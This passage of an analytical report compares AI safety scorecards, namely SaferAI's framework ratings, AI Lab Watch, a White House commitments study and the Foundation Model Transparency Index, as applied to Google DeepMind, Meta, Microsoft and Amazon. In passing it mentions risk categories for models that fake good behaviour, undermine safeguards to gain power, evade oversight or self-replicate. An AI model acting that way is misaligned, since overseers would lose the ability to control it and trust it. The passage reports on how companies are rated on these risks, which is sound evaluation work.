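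These measures protect model weights from theft, so they do little for a model that anyone can download, such as Ergo. The safeguards that matter for Ergo are those built into the model, and SaferAI gave Amazon only 25% for its measures against misuse. The framework states that Amazon trains its models to resist customers' attempts to remove safeguards through fine-tuning, but it does not specify how resistant the models must be.

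Amazon scored 8% for monitoring its models and safeguards over time. SaferAI found no plan to check whether safeguards continue to work after release, and no account of how Amazon allows for later improvements to a model. Amazon commits to finding, before release, the "outer bounds" of what a model can do, but it does not explain how. Its score for the risk treatment dimension was 23%, the average of its scores for monitoring and safeguards (38%).

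Amazon scored 11% on risk identification. Like Microsoft, it covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and did not explain why it left out manipulation and loss of control. SaferAI also wrongly faults Amazon for omitting nuclear and radiological risks, which Amazon's weapons threshold explicitly includes. The mistake probably did not lower Amazon's 25% mark for the areas it covered, since Microsoft got the same mark for the same three areas.

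Amazon had the highest mark of any company for looking for unknown risks, at only 10%. SaferAI gave it this mark for writing that its internal and external red-teamers are critical in surfacing "early insights" into emerging capabilities. SaferAI wanted a dedicated search for new kinds of risk, with details of who would carry it out and how much time and access they would have.

Amazon set a single threshold for each of its three risks. SaferAI preferred a series of levels, because a company with only one threshold has no earlier point at which it must begin to add safeguards. SaferAI credited Amazon for explaining how it could measure uplift. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have access to a model with people who do not, and might count how many in each group complete the same biology task. Amazon did not specify how large the difference would have to be to reach the threshold,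 so it got 25% for quantitative thresholds.

Amazon's commitment to stop was weaker than Microsoft's, although both got 25%. The company promised not to deploy a model that crossed a threshold until it had suitable safeguards, but it did not promise to stop developing the model. SaferAI was also unsure whether "deploy" included internal use. If it did not, Amazon's staff could use a model that the company considered too dangerous to release.

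In governance, Amazon got 75% for its release decisions and 50% for reporting risks to its leaders. If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review the safeguards before deciding on release. Amazon also got 75% for sharing information with other companies and governments. It got 0% for internal audit, board oversight, whistleblowing and risk culture, which the framework does not mention.

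SaferAI's marks for external audit are hard to justify. Amazon got 50% because it uses outside red-teamers, although SaferAI noted that Amazon does not specify whether they are independent in the way auditors are. Microsoft got 10%, although it also planned to involve outside experts in evaluations and security tests where appropriate. This difference changes the overall score by a full point, more than the gap between the two companies' overall scores.

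### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind covered more kinds of risk than any other company. SaferAI wanted frameworks to include weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and only Google DeepMind's included all four. Google DeepMind also set two levels for "instrumental reasoning", a model's ability to understand its situation and avoid oversight well enough to undermine human control. SaferAI gave the company 75% for coverage.

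Google DeepMind also did well at explaining how secure its models had to be. It used security levels from the research organisation RAND and gave reasons for its choice of level for each capability. One reason was that anyone who stole a model able to speed up AI research could use it to build still more powerful models. Stelling and colleagues say it was one of only two companies to get more than 0% for quantitative security targets, although their table shows the second company only at 10%.

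It lost points because it often left important terms undefined or kept its options open. It described its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of "severe harm", but did not define severe harm, so it got 10% for describing how much risk it would accept. It also got 10% for its commitment to pause. It got 12% for governance, where SaferAI found no named risk owners, no plan for incidents and nothing about whistleblowing.

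Google DeepMind updated its framework from version 2.0 to 3.0 while SaferAI was working on its ratings, and SaferAI lowered several of the company's marks as a result. In version 2.0, the company promised that it "will" update its safety cases (arguments, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release) through further attacks on its safeguards. In version 3.0, it wrote that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. It had also defined one of its thresholds for AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024, and it removed that number in the new version. It replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function".

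These changes do not prove that Google DeepMind became less careful, since a company could simplify a public document while improving its internal procedures, as Stelling and colleagues point out. But they found no explanation for the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google DeepMind had learned that a commitment was badly designed or wanted more freedom. SaferAI also did not update all of its own text, and its summary of Google DeepMind's strengths still lists the three councils, although the company had removed their names.

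Unlike most of the other frameworks, Meta's started with the catastrophes the company wanted to prevent and then identified the abilities a model would need to cause them. One scenario was a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, which might end in a ransom demand or the theft of company secrets. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for risk modelling and 75% for describing the outcomes it would not accept, the highest mark of any company on each. It also gave Meta 63% for its plans to look for new risks after release, such as workshops with experts, although Meta did not say how often it would hold them.

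Meta also made a clear promise to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. SaferAI gave Meta 50% for this because the threshold was high. A model reached it only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's scenarios. A model that made an attack much easier might not count if attackers could already carry it out another way.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft also compared their models with what was already available. One argument for doing so is that a company adds little danger by releasing something attackers can already get elsewhere. Another, made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is that strict fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. SaferAI worries that if one company releases a dangerous model, the standard falls for everyone else. Both positions seem right. The comparison measures how much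 risk a company's own model adds, but the public also needs to know the total risk.

Meta set fairly clear security standards but did not explain how it would meet them. It would let only a small number of experts access its most dangerous models. SaferAI gave it 75% for this standard but only 10% for the measures to meet it. Amazon described its measures in detail but set a vaguer standard.

SaferAI gave Meta 15% for governance and 0% for whistleblowing. Meta later disclosed a whistleblowing policy to the Future of Life Institute, but the 0% is still correct under SaferAI's rules because Meta's framework did not mention the policy.

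### How the ratings have changed

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, using all the documents companies had made public. By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring only their safety frameworks, using 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100%, as Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling and colleagues published their paper in December 2025 and revised it in 2026.

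SaferAI narrowed the evidence for three reasons. A published framework commits a company to future behaviour, whereas a model card or research paper may only describe something the company did once. Some companies also publish far more than others, and SaferAI did not want to reward them for volume. Finally, model cards vary too much in detail to compare easily, even within the same company.

The change makes the first two rounds hard to compare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. Both publish a lot of safety research, which no longer counted, so their scores could have fallen even if their frameworks had not changed.

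Scores from July 2025 and the paper should be easier to compare, because SaferAI aims to keep its method fixed. Meta's overall score fell only from 22% to 21%, but its score for risk identification fell from 33% to 23%. SaferAI must have changed its scoring of the same text, because Stelling and colleagues mention updates only by xAI and Google DeepMind during their analysis, and Meta did not replace its framework until April 2026. The change may have come from SaferAI's consistency checks, in which it reviewed the other companies' marks each time one company updated its framework.

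A fall of 10 points in one dimension would lower the overall score by 2.5 points if nothing else changed. Meta's overall score fell by only about one point, so SaferAI must have raised some of its other marks. The overall scores therefore seem more reliable than the dimension scores. If one dimension can move by 10 points while the framework stays the same, the difference between Microsoft's 13% and Amazon's 16% for risk analysis probably means little.

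At least three of the four companies have changed their frameworks since SaferAI rated them. SaferAI finished its assessment before Anthropic published a new policy in February 2026, the same month Microsoft revised its framework. SaferAI almost certainly scored Microsoft's older version, because it faults the company for omitting manipulation and loss of control, which the current version includes. If these additions raised Microsoft's coverage mark from 25% to 50%, its overall score would rise by about 1.25 points.

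Meta's scores are also for a framework it no longer uses. The new one covers loss of control, which the old one did not. It also names the two executives who set a model's risk level, which should help with the criterion on risk owners, where Meta got 10%. SaferAI criticised Google DeepMind for having only one threshold in most areas, and the company's 2026 framework adds a lower tier for some risks. Amazon's current framework covers the same three areas as the one SaferAI scored.

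### Is the standard too high?

The main objection to these ratings is that SaferAI expects too much. Airlines and nuclear power stations developed their procedures over decades, often in response to accidents. AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, and they are trying to prepare for dangers that may not exist yet. The best company in the industry gets 34%, which could reflect a problem with the test.

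Stelling and colleagues agree that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose a demanding standard to show how far the companies are from what regulators and the public would expect of other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI companies have less room to learn from mistakes. An airline can investigate a crash and improve its procedures, but an AI company might not get the chance to do the same if its model helped someone start a pandemic. Many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that experts broadly supported in a 2023 survey, and some resemble parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

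The peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The paper's abstract gives the ceiling as 51%, but this seems to be a mistake. That figure results from using OpenAI's score for risk analysis, 28%, instead of the ceiling for that dimension, 39%.

The ceiling also has weaknesses. It uses the highest of 12 marks on each criterion, so errors in SaferAI's marking are more likely to raise it than lower it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the most advanced, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. A company can more easily promise strict precautions if it does not expect to build a model that would require them. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, has the highest marks for external audits and management risk committees.

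A stricter version of the same calculation, using only the best marks of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, avoids most of these problems. It gives a maximum score of about 39%, which is roughly twice what any of the four scored and higher than Anthropic's 34%. All four companies have large legal and security departments, and each of these commitments already appears in at least one of their frameworks, so they could improve a good deal by copying each other.

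The objection is much stronger for some criteria than for others. To get full marks for risk analysis, a company would have to state how likely its model is to cause a given amount of damage, which nobody can yet calculate reliably. All 12 companies got 0% for expressing their risk tolerance fully in numbers. SaferAI accepts that the methods for this dimension may not exist yet. Governance requires no scientific breakthrough, since banks have long had risk committees, internal auditors and chief risk officers. The peer ceiling for governance is 75%, and the four companies scored between 12% and 25%.

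## AI Lab Watch, one researcher's scorecard

SaferAI scores what companies promise in their frameworks, but Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the 2023 reviewers, was more interested in what they do. Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on April 30, 2024, rebuilt it in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September. Its scores describe the companies as of mid-2025, before Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft adopted their current safety frameworks, so they are not current.

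Stein-Perlman's purpose was narrower than the Future of Life Institute's. He wrote on the site that he was worried about powerful future AI causing an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent disaster. He listed things companies could do to make this less likely, collected public information on whether they were doing them, and scored each company on each one. None of his categories covers privacy, bias or watermarking.

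As he reported in *Questions for labs*, he also sent the companies questions in 2024 about practices he could find no public information on. He failed to reach Microsoft, and after a week he had heard from only one person, who wrote in a personal capacity and answered none of the questions. His marks therefore depend on what companies had chosen to make public.

### The categories and the scores

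Stein-Perlman grouped his criteria into seven categories. These are the weights and scores as of July 13, 2025:

| Category | Weight | What a company should do | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test models for dangerous capabilities, and prepare to check how they would act when the stakes are high | 29% | 1% | 1% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safeguards to gain power | 8% | 2% | 2% |
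| Boosting safety research | 14% | Do and publish research on extreme risks, and help outside researchers | 56% | 28% | 15% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to stop people causing catastrophes with models that run on the company's servers | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect model weights and code from the world's most capable hackers | 5% | 0% | 0% |
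| Sharing information on risks | 8% | Disclose incidents, risks and capabilities | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult | 26% | 0% | 1% |
| Overall | 100% | | 21% | 5% | 3% |

Anthropic came first with 27%, and OpenAI got 17%. xAI tied with Microsoft at 3%, and DeepSeek got 1%. Stein-Perlman did not cover Amazon.

Each category's weight reflects both how important the category was for safety at the time and how much an outsider could learn from its criteria. A low weight can therefore mean that the researcher thought a subject mattered less, or that he could not measure it well from public information. Security may have a low weight for the second reason, since he often warned readers that its quality was hard to judge from outside.

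Google DeepMind's overall score is the sum of its category scores, each multiplied by its weight:

(0.27 × 29) + (0.21 × 8) + (0.14 × 56) + (0.12 × 4) + (0.12 × 5) + (0.08 × 13) + (0.06 × 26)

= 7.83 + 1.68 + 7.84 + 0.48 + 0.60 + 1.04 + 1.56 = 21.03

About three quarters of this comes from risk assessment and safety research, which contributed almost equally, although risk assessment has nearly twice the weight. Scheming has the second-highest weight but made little difference to any company's total. Five of the seven companies got 2% for it and the best got 8%, so it added at most 1.26 points to the gap between any two companies.

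The same sum for Meta gives 4.61, of which 3.92 points, or 85%, come from safety research. For Microsoft it gives 2.85, of which 2.10 points, or 74%, come from safety research. Without that category, both companies would have scored below 1%. The gap between them comes almost entirely from how much they had done for safety research, and very little from how they tested or protected their own models.

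Meta's points in this category probably came partly from its open models. The category rewards companies for giving outside researchers deep access to models, and anyone who has a model's weights can study or retrain it freely. In an earlier list, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, Stein-Perlman named the release of Llama's weights as Meta's contribution and wrote "Nothing" for Microsoft, so Microsoft's 15% probably came mostly from its published research. Meta launched Muse Spark without open weights, so it might deserve less of this credit today.

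Stein-Perlman changed the marks a little after July. By the last version of the site, Meta's score for risk assessment had risen from 1% to 6%, and its score for safety research had fallen from 28% to 25%. With July's weights and no other changes, Meta's total would have been about 5.5%.

### The objections

Many of the objections date from the launch in 2024, when the scorecard had different categories, including deployment, training and internal governance. One detailed critique came from someone at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that was then co-sponsoring an AI safety bill in California. He thought the deployment category penalised companies for releasing model weights, which he did not think was clearly bad. He also pointed out that Meta had held back some image and video models because of the danger of deepfakes, so it was evidently weighing risks and benefits.

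Another commenter, who had advised on the project, first thought this was a misreading but agreed after looking again. Some deployment criteria were based on particular safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, which a company cannot enforce once anyone can download its model. He argued that those safeguards were not worthwhile for the models of the time, which posed little risk. A company would lose points for releasing such a model even if it had an excellent process for assessing risk and its decision was reasonable.

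Stein-Perlman agreed that it was a flaw to mark down sensible companies for lacking safeguards while their models were still harmless, though he doubted that fixing it would change any company's score. He suggested giving credit to a company that either checked its customers' identities or showed that it was ready to start once its models became dangerous enough. The adviser objected that companies could then earn points just by saying they would do something, and he wanted them to demonstrate it, particularly for security.

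The 2025 version still had part of this problem, because its misuse category covers only models that people use through a company's servers. But the release of weights can explain very little of Meta's 5%. If Stein-Perlman had given Meta the same marks as Google DeepMind for both misuse and security, Meta would have gained 1.08 points. Meta lost far more points by scoring 1% for risk assessment, and a company can test a model for dangerous capabilities whether or not it plans to release the weights.

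The critic from the Center for AI Safety also thought the scorecard was too concerned with AI systems escaping human control. Its stated scope was extreme risks in general, but a company earned twice as many points for having someone work on "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) as for red-teaming. He suspected that the same kind of work earned points again in two other categories. Stein-Perlman thanked him and said he had some factual disagreements, but did not list them. The rebuilt scorecard kept the emphasis, with 21% of the weight on scheming and 12% on misuse. But this had little effect on the results. Swapping those two weights would lower Google DeepMind's score by about 0.4 points and raise no company's by more than a point.

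The critics' strongest objection was about security. Several found it odd that the first version rated OpenAI and Anthropic above Google, which has protected valuable systems for far longer and, as one critic noted, reliably does basic things such as giving staff hardware login keys. Stein-Perlman shared their impression but replied that he could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture what Google did well. He asked for suggestions and received one, that somebody could perhaps make a checklist.

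In 2025 he ranked Google DeepMind first for security, with a score of only 5%. By then the category measured whether companies were preparing to withstand top-priority attacks by the world's most capable hackers, and he did not think any of them were. Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* page lists an issue of his newsletter titled "AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights". Microsoft could therefore score 0% and still have good ordinary security.

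Microsoft's 1% for risk assessment is harder to interpret. The critic was surprised by it in 2024, because Microsoft had promised the White House that it would test its models for dangerous capabilities and he assumed it was doing so. The mark was still 1% in July 2025, five months after Microsoft published a framework with detailed plans for testing. Stein-Perlman seems to have wanted published evidence of the tests, but in June 2025 he published an essay arguing that companies' reports on such tests mostly failed to support their claims. If he had trusted Microsoft enough to give it Google DeepMind's 29% for risk assessment, its overall score would have risen from 3% to 10%.

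### One person's numbers

Stein-Perlman chose the criteria, the weights and the marks himself. At the launch he described the project as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me", although friends had given him advice. One visitor complained that the site contained nothing about who he was or why anyone should trust him. Another wanted to try different weights, so Stein-Perlman promptly made a spreadsheet that readers could copy and change.

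The choice of weights matters less than one might expect. If all seven categories in the July 2025 scorecard counted equally, Google DeepMind would get 20%, Meta 4% and Microsoft 3%. Anthropic would still come first and OpenAI third. Meta beat or equalled Microsoft in every category except planning, where it was one point behind, so almost any set of weights would put Meta ahead.

Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI is less secure. OpenAI scored much higher on sharing information about risks (32% to Google DeepMind's 13%) but much lower on safety research. Moving ten percentage points of weight from research to information sharing, which would also be defensible, would put OpenAI narrowly in front.

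Changing the category weights leaves the marks unchanged, and those were also one person's judgement. Unlike the 2023 reviewers and SaferAI, Stein-Perlman had only readers who wrote in to check his marks. He acknowledged on the site that the marks and weights were "largely judgment calls" and that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly thought of the site as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why it displayed so many numbers, he answered that they conveyed a lot of real information, that they were much better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers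 find the interesting parts, usually the categories where companies differed most.

That is a reasonable defence of the category scores, but a weaker one of the overall percentages, which do not point readers to any particular evidence. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and got no answer. As in the 2023 review, a percentage is only a share of the points available for a list of practices, so a company with 42% would not be twice as safe as Google DeepMind.

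### How it ended

Stein-Perlman originally meant AI Lab Watch to attract attention, but some weeks before the launch he decided it would not, and he published it largely to find out from readers whether to continue. He thought a scorecard for the public would need criteria that more people could accept, a credible organisation behind it, and recognised experts to do the scoring, and he expected somebody else to produce one soon. The Future of Life Institute's index, first published later that year, fits this description well, and the institute has reused his tracking of companies' safety research.

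He was also looking for an institution to take over AI Lab Watch, and does not seem to have found one. In May 2025 he announced in the AI Lab Watch newsletter that he was building a second site, on companies' tests for dangerous capabilities, and planned to expand it. In September, Stein-Perlman added a notice to the scorecard that he was no longer maintaining it and might return to it or hand it to someone else. The last of the newsletter's 20 issues, from the same month, covers companies' lobbying on AI regulation, which the critic from the Center for AI Safety had wanted him to score. By 2026, Stein-Perlman described his work as research on priorities for longtermist philanthropy, or donations meant to improve the long-run future.

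Working alone let Stein-Perlman move quickly. The day after Google DeepMind published its first safety framework, he published a critique calling it "weak and unambitious". He could also rebuild the whole scorecard when he became dissatisfied with it, without persuading a panel or a board.

The researcher redid the content from scratch in 2025, so scores from before and after the rebuild are not comparable. About four months later he lost interest and stopped. AI Lab Watch therefore offers almost no evidence on whether any company improved. Its old scores can also mislead readers, because the July scorecard was labeled "Up to date as of July 13" with no year.

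## Yes-or-no scoring: the White House commitments study and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

SaferAI's and Stein-Perlman's marks both depended heavily on judgement. Two overlapping groups of academics have tried to rely on it less by using binary scoring. They break a broad question into many narrow ones and write a test for each. A company gets one point if public evidence shows that it passes a test, and none otherwise.

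In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used yes-or-no scoring to check whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the US government. They expected it to reduce subjectivity, because narrow questions are easier to decide and scorers only have to distinguish a 0 from a 1. They concede that a yes or no leaves out useful information, but argue that many such scores together can give a more detailed picture.

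Yes-or-no scoring still requires someone to decide what counts as a pass. One indicator is whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, a company has to name such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google passed because its team reviews products before launch. Microsoft failed although it has a responsible AI council, and Meta failed although it supports teams that build safety tools. Both might have received partial marks on SaferAI's scale.

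### The promises and the evidence

In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and three other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders for reporting flaws and publish their models' limitations. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they did so.

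Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to a passage in the original text. They searched each company's publications by hand, used an AI search engine to find more, and accepted evidence up to December 31, 2024. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, they excluded journalism, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish.

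Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored zero on them. A zero therefore shows only that the researchers did not find enough evidence, not that the company broke the commitment.

The researchers also had to decide which models the promises covered. All four companies signed the July version, which applied only to models more powerful overall than the best ones then available, such as GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than a company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored every company on its flagship model at the end of 2024, which made the companies easier to compare. But they may have scored some companies on models that the July version did not cover. For Microsoft, they relied heavily on documents about its own model Phi-4, and it is doubtful that Phi-4 was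 more powerful overall than GPT-4.

### What the four companies scored

OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. Google scored 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. These are their points for each commitment:

| Commitment | Points available | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
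| Security of model weights | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 20 |

The four companies had identical results on 21 of the 30 indicators. They all passed 17 of those, so each scored at least 57%. Some of the 17 were easy to pass. For example, all 16 companies in the study got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

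All four companies failed the same four indicators. None had published evidence of a programme for detecting insider threats to its models. None had a lasting arrangement for giving the government non-public information about its models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. None of the 16 companies got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft had hosted a series with the comedian Trevor Noah, but the researchers wanted something more sustained.

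The fourth shared failure was the range of risks covered by red-teaming. To pass, a company had to cover everything on the White House's list, from biological weapons to bias. Google covered a broad range of risks but not how its models interact with tools and other systems, so it got the same 0 as companies that published nothing on the subject. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also left out self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself.

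The companies differ only on the remaining nine indicators. Google passed six of them. It had used outside red-teamers and reported on safety tests and risks to society, such as bias. Microsoft passed five. It was the only one of the four to have started a new reward scheme for reporting AI flaws and to have published the results of its red-teaming. It lost a point on safety tests because its results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Microsoft scored high here but got 3% from AI Lab Watch, mainly because the two scorecards measure different things.

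Amazon and Meta passed three each. Amazon described how it secures model weights, but got no credit for helping with society's greatest challenges. The researchers regarded its customers' use of its services to develop drugs and save energy as ordinary business. Meta got that point for working with Carnegie Mellon University on climate change. It lost a point because its reporting on Llama 3.3 covered weapons and child safety but not bias.

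The order of the companies partly depends on how many indicators each commitment has. Public reporting has seven, so it makes up almost a quarter of the score, while the security of model weights makes up a tenth. Wang and colleagues also publish averages in which each commitment counts equally. On that measure, Microsoft (74%) overtakes Google (72%), and Meta (63%) moves ahead of Amazon (61%).

### Questionable points

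The watermarking commitment covers only images, video and audio. Half of the 16 companies did not make models that produce any of these, but they still got all four watermarking points. This explains much of the 92% average for watermarking, the highest for any commitment. The points helped low-scoring companies most. Inflection, a chatbot developer, scored 37% but would have scored 27% without the four watermarking indicators. Among the four large companies, only Amazon benefited. It got one point for audio, which its Nova models could not produce. Leaving that indicator out would lower its score to 65.5%, just below Meta's.

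The researchers treated the security of model weights differently. They gave Meta 0 out of 3, although the commitment concerns "proprietary and unreleased" weights and anyone could download Meta's flagship model. The commitment was still relevant, because Meta had to protect the weights before release. If the researchers had left it out, Meta would have scored 20 out of 27, or 74%, slightly more than Microsoft.

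A few marks seem inconsistent with the explanations beside them. The researchers gave Amazon no point for outside red-teaming, saying they found no relevant evidence. Further down the same table, they note that Amazon reports using external red-teamers but does not publish the results. Cohere got the point just for taking part in a public red-teaming event. Amazon would have scored 70% if it had also received the point.

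Google got a point for limiting access to model weights because it gives access only to staff who need it for business purposes, though the explanation for the point does not mention weights. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud systems and other sensitive tools but got no point because it did not mention weights.

Meta's point for protecting children shows how little a yes-or-no score can convey. Meta earned it by working with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, and with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They still gave the point because their rule was to credit helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps.

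This rule is easy to apply consistently, and encryption is a hard case because it also protects privacy, which the same commitment asks companies to advance. But under the rule, a company keeps a point it earned with a partnership no matter how harmful its other conduct is. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could weigh the harmful conduct against the partnership. Wang and colleagues themselves question whether a promise as vague as "protecting children" means much.

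The White House commitments study also gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. The 16 companies could earn three points each, or 48 in total, one for each indicator. In the table of marks, Palantir gets all three of its points, which brings the total for all companies to 11, or 22.9%. In the text, Palantir is one of 11 companies with no points, which lowers the total to 8, or 16.7%. One version is probably left over from an earlier draft. The overall average of 53.3% matches the table.

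The mistake does not affect the four companies' scores, and the average is low with or without it. The low average is not strong evidence that the companies protect their weights badly, because they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But at least one company passed each of the three tests, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

### How closely the scorers agreed

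Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". Some agreement is expected by luck, because with only two possible marks, two scorers who tossed coins would agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is 0 if scorers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

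kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each scorer gives a point. Suppose both gave one 53.3% of the time, which is the rate in the final scores. By chance, they would both give a point on 28.4% of items (0.533 × 0.533) and both give none on 21.8% (0.467 × 0.467), so they would agree on 50.2%. Then:

(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.254 / 0.498 = 0.51

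The scorers therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The exact figure depends on how often each scorer gave a point, but it stays close to 0.5 for any plausible rates. By a common rule of thumb, this is "moderate" agreement, and only values above 0.6 are "substantial".

The two scorers disagreed on 117 items, an average of about seven of each company's 30. Google finished only one point ahead of Microsoft and three ahead of Amazon and Meta. All the authors discussed each disagreement before choosing a final score, so the published scores are probably more reliable than either scorer's original ones. Another team could still have resolved enough of the disagreements differently to change the ranking.

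Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording and companies' uneven documentation. They refined their tests as they went along, after seeing where they disagreed. Yes-or-no scoring still involved subjective judgment, because the scorers often had to decide what a promise meant before judging whether a company had kept it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

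Scorers agreed much more often when they judged only what a company had disclosed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses yes-or-no scoring to measure how much developers tell the public about their main foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators.

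Of the index's 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company releases it. The other 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

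| | Google | Amazon | Meta | Average of all companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 12 | 54 | 37 |
| 2024 | 47 | 41 | 60 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 | 39 | 31 | 40.69 |

One passage gives Meta's 2025 score as 28, but only 31 fits the fall of 29 points that Wan and colleagues report.

Google, Amazon and Meta each wrote a report that addressed the indicators one by one. Two members of the index team then scored each report separately, and the companies could respond. The team wrote its own reports on six other companies that had not submitted any.

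The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of items. The same calculation as before gives a kappa between 0.75 and 0.8, depending on whether it uses the average score from before or after the companies responded. The tests were more specific than the White House's promises, and the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each test, so the scorers had less to interpret.

The process also gives some idea of how much researchers miss when they rely on their own searches. For the six companies without reports, the team compared its findings with an AI agent's. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that the team had found on eight. Scores also rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies responded. Wang and colleagues did their own searching, though with some automated help, so a few of the zeros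 in the White House study are probably due to documents that the search missed.

The 2024 edition included Microsoft, but the company declined to take part in 2025. Nine other companies the team contacted also did not participate. Some gave reasons, which Wan and colleagues report anonymously: one did not regard itself as an AI developer, one thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, and one was too busy. Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports either, but the team scored them because of their importance. It could have done the same for Microsoft, so the company's refusal only partly explains its absence.

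The 2025 edition seems to be the latest. Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more about training data in a 2026 edition, because EU law requires them to publish a summary of that data. The 2025 scores are for Google's Gemini 2.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Meta's Llama 4, and all three companies have since released newer models.

### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 (40 in the abstract). Wan and colleagues present this as a decline in transparency, but they also changed the test and which companies they scored.

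Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Many became harder. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development. To get credit for a reproducible test, it has to publish the code and prompts. Other changes made points easier to get. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of data instead of all.

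The choice of companies mattered even more. The 2025 edition added several low scorers, including xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. Wan and colleagues give enough detail to work out the change for eight of the nine companies that they scored in both years:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | +31 |
| Writer | +16 |
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
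| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

These changes average −5.75 points, a third of the fall in the published average. The score of the ninth company, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. Most of the published decline therefore comes from scoring different companies. The small falls at Google and Amazon may mean only that the test became harder.

Meta's fall is too large to dismiss in this way, especially since IBM and Writer improved on the same test. Meta had the highest score of any company in 2023, but by 2025 it had the lowest of the six companies included in all three editions. It published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2. It also stopped disclosing which behaviours it permits and prohibits in its model, how it instructs the people who create training data, and what the stages of training are. For Llama 2 it had disclosed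 how many chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only their type and total running time.

### Transparency and safety

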